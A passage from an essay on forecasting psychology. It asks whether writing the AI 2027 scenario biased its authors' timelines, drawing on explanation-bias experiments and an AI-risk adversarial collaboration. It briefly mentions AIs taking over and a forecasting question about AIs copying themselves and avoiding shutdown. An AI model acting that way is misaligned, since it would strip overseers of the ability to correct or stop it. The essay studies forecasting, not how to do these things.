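After a few minutes of explaining, students' estimates of the correlation went from positive to negative, or doubled. Explaining a second possibility removed the effect completely, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first. Students who explained why risk-takers do worse and then why risk-taking makes no difference gave about the same estimates as the control group, though averaging the two explanations would have produced a lower estimate.

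Hirt and Markman think a second explanation makes people realise how unpredictable the outcome is, so they go on to think of other possibilities themselves. When the students gave reasons for their estimates, those who had explained only one relationship mentioned 1.29 different relationships on average, and those who had explained two mentioned 1.58, about as many as the control group. The students with a single explanation were as sure of their estimates as anyone else, so their confidence wouldn't have warned them that something had gone wrong. In a third study, Hirt and Markman found that the plausibility of the alternative mattered.

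AI 2027 has two endings, but they separate only in autumn 2027, after the AIs have automated most of the research. The authors explained two ways in which the intelligence explosion could turn out but only one date for it. If the students' results apply, writing the second ending would have reduced any bias about whether the AIs take over, but done little about the timeline. Even the effect on the takeover bias may have been small, since the authors had doubts about the hopeful ending. To correct a bias towards 2027, the team would have had to write an equally detailed story in which nothing dramatic happens until, say, 2036, and believe in it while writing.

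Tetlock's experts also considered several possibilities, which made their forecasts worse. But the students explained two competing outcomes and then gave one estimate, while the experts gave each of many detailed branches its own probability and could overestimate all of them. An author who writes several scenarios to protect their forecasts should probably choose a few that can't all be true and set their probabilities together.

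Some evidence suggests that a modest amount of scenario training does no harm. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, trained some participants in scenario development and others in reasoning about probability. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the programme a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their decisions, though it took less than an hour a year. But the scenario training mostly taught people to question assumptions, identify what drives events and consider the best and worst cases. It also told them that their probabilities had to add up to 100%, which Tetlock's experts had lost sight of. The training did not involve writing a long story, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of writing AI 2027.

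Good Judgment's *A Better Crystal Ball* supports having policymakers imagine a range of futures and then giving them regular forecasts of which one is emerging. The AI 2027 team did something like the second step when they graded their scenario against the events of 2025, but they had only one detailed future to compare with.

### Compared with eight weeks of argument

The obvious comparison is structured debate, the other main way people try to improve a forecast by thinking harder. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. The half of the group worried about AI spent a median of 31 hours on it, and the sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, spent a median of 80. By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well.

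The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. The researchers also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer together. One of the best asked whether an evaluator such as METR would find AIs able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown, but it could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

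In Istanbul, adding a few words about Poland more than tripled the average estimate. The two studies measured different things in different people, so the sizes of their effects are only roughly comparable. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Istanbul forecasters were making up a number on the spot for an event few of them had probably thought much about, while the people in the AI debate already had settled opinions.

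Kokotajlo and Lifland were more like the second group when they wrote about AI timelines, which they had been forecasting for years. One would expect writing a story to have little effect on those forecasts and more on their views about matters they had hardly considered, such as what chatbots would come to say about their own feelings or what a working lie detector would do to a government. The record fits this well, but it would fit whether they were learning or fooling themselves, since either can easily change the mind of a person without a settled view.

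The institute also reported that one of the most informative things for both sides to learn was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. People who share an office while writing a scenario learn this every day.

### From students to scenario authors

Hirt and Markman's students had eight minutes to read about the fire fighters, while the AI 2027 team worked for most of a year. More time doesn't necessarily mean less bias, because psychologists have found that simulating an event repeatedly can strengthen the effect, and the team rewrote its story many times. But the team also spent those months building models, playing games in which other people chose the moves, and answering criticism from more than 100 readers, whereas the students heard no objections to their explanations.

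Hirt and Markman also designed the material so that any student could find support for any explanation. Scenario authors sometimes try to explain an outcome and can't, as happened with the AI 2027 team's better ending. The experiments on explaining an outcome provide little evidence about how such a failure affects a forecast. If people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine it, as many psychologists think, failing to write a coherent story about an outcome should make it seem less likely. That judgment may be a sound inference or another form of the same bias.

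There also seems to be no published experiment that measured people's AI forecasts before and after they read a scenario such as AI 2027. Such an experiment would be worth running, but it wouldn't settle whether writing a scenario changes the author's own forecasts. Readers are given a finished story that somebody else chose, much like Carroll's students, whereas authors choose a future they already consider likely, know which parts they made up to fill a gap, and have seen the drafts that didn't work.

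While the two men worked on a story set in 2027, Lifland's median moved towards that year, as one would expect from the bias, but Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to 2028. The bias may still have affected Kokotajlo, but if so, other influences outweighed it. For example, news about AI alone might have moved his median to 2029, and months of imagining 2027 might have pulled it back to 2028.
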